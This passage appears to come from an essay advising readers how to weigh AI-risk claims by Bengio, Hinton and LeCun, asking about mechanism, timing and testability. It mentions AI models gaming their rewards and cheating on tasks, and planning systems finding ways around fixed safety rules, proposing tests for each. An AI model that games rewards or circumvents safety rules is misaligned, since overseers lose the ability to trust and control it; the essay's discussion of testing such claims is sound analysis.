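Having an interest in a claim is a reason for others to check it, but does not make it false. The company heads in Todd's comparison had the strongest motive to exaggerate, yet their forecasts were more accurate than those of the superforecasters, who had little to gain. It helps to ask whether the opinion came before the interest. LeCun was already calm about AI in 2015, long before his start-up existed, though he was then working for Facebook. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds against their own interests, since they had to accept that their life's work might do great harm. Bengio has also admitted to motivated reasoning, which had made him too calm.

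### What can a reader do?

Some philosophers doubt that laypeople can work out which expert to trust at all. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply to Goldman's approach, starts from the fact that experts have far more training, so a novice is unlikely to settle the issue directly. But a reader can avoid deciding which founder is the better expert by asking three easier questions about each claim: what mechanism would cause or prevent the harm, by what date, and what test could show the claim to be wrong before then?

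Bengio's argument that larger models get better at gaming their rewards is fairly testable. He gives no date for a catastrophe, but others can check the argument now by giving successive models the same tasks and counting how often each one cheats. If cheating fell steadily as models grew, and nobody had trained specifically against it, his argument would be weaker.

LeCun offers the reassurance that language models will never be capable enough to threaten humanity because learning from text is too limited, but similar predictions have a poor record. He also argues that engineers can write fixed safety rules into a planning system. Someone could test this by building such a system, giving it a goal that conflicts with the rules, and seeing whether it finds a way around them as its planning improves.

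Hinton's warning about subgoals also describes a mechanism that people can test on a small scale. His remark that Congress may have only one year left is a claim about timing and institutions, the areas where his record is worst. No single correction to his dates would work, because two developments he forecast took about twice as long as he expected, while his 2015 estimate for human-level AI was apparently decades too late.

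A founder's record is most useful for judging claims about which methods will work, and somewhat useful for claims about what AI will be able to do in the next year or two. It is little help with claims about institutions, distant dates or catastrophe. A warning without a date or a test may still be true, but readers can judge it only by the mechanism it describes, and the speaker's Turing Award is very little evidence for it.
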